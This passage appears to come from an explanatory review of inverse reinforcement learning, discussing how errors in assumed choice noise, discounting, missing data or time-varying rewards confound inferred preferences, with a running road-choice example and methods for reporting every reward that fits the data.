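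Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they are exact opposites. Any error in the discount factor or in the assumed consequences of actions can lead to a distance of 0.5.

They also show that a tiny error in the choice probabilities can produce almost the maximum distance. For example, suppose a driver very slightly prefers road A and takes it 50.1% of the time. If the modeler estimates 49.9%, the inferred preference reverses. This mistake would barely matter to a nearly indifferent driver. But a driver with a strong preference and a high temperature would make the same choices, and the mistake could matter a great deal to her.

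These are worst cases, like the contrived person in Hong and colleagues' negative result. A reward function built from a few features, such as minutes and turns, usually can't add a large bonus on one street and cancel it on the next step. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward in this way may avoid some of the problems, provided that the true reward meets the same restriction. Their results rule out a general guarantee but don't show how large the errors are in typical studies.

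### When apparent errors may not be errors

The reverse substitution happens when a model attributes to error something that has another cause. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) gives an example from research on learning. In many studies, people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at unknown rates. Models fitted to their choices suggest that they learn more from good news than bad about the option they chose, and more from bad news than good about the option they rejected. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.

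Godara fitted the same kind of model to simulated learners who updated their beliefs perfectly, and the fits showed the same biases. An ideal learner who starts with every payoff rate equally plausible moves her estimate a third of the way toward the first outcome, whether it is good or bad. After ten outcomes, she moves it only a thirteenth of the way toward the next one. The standard model keeps this fraction constant. Both a falling learning rate and a confirmation bias make people switch options less often, so the model reproduces the reduced switching by adding a bias.

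A better fit from adding a bias is weak evidence that people have the bias if the simpler model also left out the falling learning rate, though people may still learn imperfectly.

Incomplete records can create apparent errors too. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, an ordinary model will assign B the higher reward and count 25% of the doctors' choices as errors. Acting on that reward would give a quarter of the patients the wrong treatment.

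Benac and colleagues fit one reward for all patients and then hold it fixed. They look for the smallest adjustments to each patient's reward that would make the doctors' actions look nearly optimal. In their experiments, these adjustments grew with the amount of information they had hidden. The method can suggest how much information might be missing, but it assumes that the doctors are experts. If the doctors choose badly, it will attribute their mistakes to missing information.

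Some recent models also let the reward change over time. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) infers changing reward weights from the movements of mice. Its tests on simulated tasks with known rewards show that the method can recover a changing reward when its assumptions hold, but nobody can check the rewards inferred for the mice.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when the reward can change over time, the ambiguity arises again at every time step. Suppose a driver takes road A on nine days out of ten. The best fixed probability for road A, 0.9, gives a total log-likelihood of −3.25 nats, while a reward that can change every day can bring the total close to zero by favoring whichever road she took. Held-out days would expose this overfitting, since the model has no basis for predicting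 her choices on them.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* favors rewards that switch rarely or share a few features. Even with these restrictions, gradual changes in behavior are harder to interpret. A driver who slowly stops taking road A may have come to dislike it or learned something about road B.

### Observing people in different situations

The most direct remedy is to find situations where the competing explanations predict different choices. At junctions where road A passes a school and saves no time, drivers who care only about time would take A 50% of the time at any temperature, so an observed rate of 18% would rule out that explanation. An intermediate rate would support a mixture of the two explanations. If drivers took A 35% of the time there, a school penalty of 1.1 and a temperature of 1.8 near schools would fit both kinds of school junction.

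This works only if the temperature is the same at both kinds of junction. If the modeler lets it differ between them, a figure of 18% still shows that drivers dislike passing the school, but not how much.

When choices follow a softmax over soft values with a known temperature, demonstrations in as few as two environments can also determine the reward, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by choosing environments that reveal the least certain parts of the reward. This method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the other methods tested to learn rewards that worked equally well across environments. If the assumed temperature is wrong, its guarantees include an extra error that more data won't remove.

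### Evidence about errors from outside the choices

Modelers can also measure the error separately. *How Soon Is Now?* (Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, 2017) estimated present bias at between 0.902 and 0.924 in experiments with money. Using 0.91 in the two-reward example fixes the rewards at about 30.8 and 32.3. But it found present bias only when people received same-day payments immediately after the experiment. Assuming the same value for juice or exercise would be risky.

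Another approach learns from people whose rewards are already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict the reward directly from behavior, without a model of how people plan. The network came close to the best possible performance on an earlier benchmark of flawed behavior. However, the behavior it is applied to must come from the same kind of people and situations as the training data. Researchers usually know the reward only in games and laboratory tasks, where people may make different errors than they do elsewhere.

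### How much could the model have fitted?

The restrictiveness measure from *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* compares a model's error on invented data with that of a simple baseline:

$$\text{restrictiveness} = \frac{\text{model's average error on invented data}}{\text{simple baseline's average error on the same data}}$$

For the school example, we can draw each of the two percentages uniformly at random from 0 to 100. We then fit each model as closely as possible and compare its squared error with that of always predicting 50%.

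| Model | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|
| Time only, one temperature | 50% |
| Time only, separate temperature near schools | 12.5% |
| Time and a school penalty, one temperature | 0% |

The penalty model can fit any two percentages, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it. The model with two temperatures can't put the percentages on opposite sides of 50%, so its perfect fit counts slightly in its favor. This would be true even if drivers did dislike the school, so the less flexible model isn't necessarily the one with the right reward.

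Adding a third kind of junction makes both models more restrictive, because neither has a spare parameter for it. Exclusion restrictions also make models of discounting more restrictive. These models can otherwise fit any choices, but Abbring and Daljord show that exclusion restrictions rule out some patterns. How restrictive a model appears also depends on how the modeler draws the invented data, which should cover behavior that is plausible but not already known to be true.

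### Reporting every reward that fits about equally well

When the available data can't settle the reward, modelers can report the whole set that fits. If the temperature near schools is $\sigma$, the penalty that fits is $2 - \sigma/2$:

| Temperature near schools | School penalty | Extra time drivers would accept to avoid it | Chance of taking A when it saves no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 45 seconds | 18% |
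| 2 | 1.0 | 30 seconds | 38% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 15 seconds | 46% |
| 4 | 0 | None | 50% |

If drivers are at least as erratic near schools as elsewhere, road A is the better choice under every reward in the set when it saves more than 45 seconds. For smaller savings, the app should report that drivers' preferences are uncertain. The last column shows which new observation would narrow the set.

With real data, the set should also include rewards that fit slightly worse than the best one. For one uncertain quantity, a common cutoff is 1.92 nats of total log-likelihood below the best fit, half of the 3.84 that Rust's likelihood-ratio test uses. Like the chi-squared tests of career models, this cutoff can be too strict in large samples, so the analysis is worth repeating with a looser cutoff to see whether the advice changes.

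The set should cover different accounts of error as well as different reward weights. Villin and colleagues calculate a region of plausible rewards, but they assume one choice rule. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together from movements around a small grid. Several combinations often fit the same few actions, so the paper gives each combination a probability and compares these probabilities with the explanations that people find plausible.

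When two explanations predict all the data equally well, their relative probability depends only on what the modeler assumed beforehand. A modeler who initially thinks distraction is four times as likely as dislike of the school will still think so after observing a million trips past the same two kinds of junction. If the modeler reports that assumption alongside the result, readers can substitute their own.
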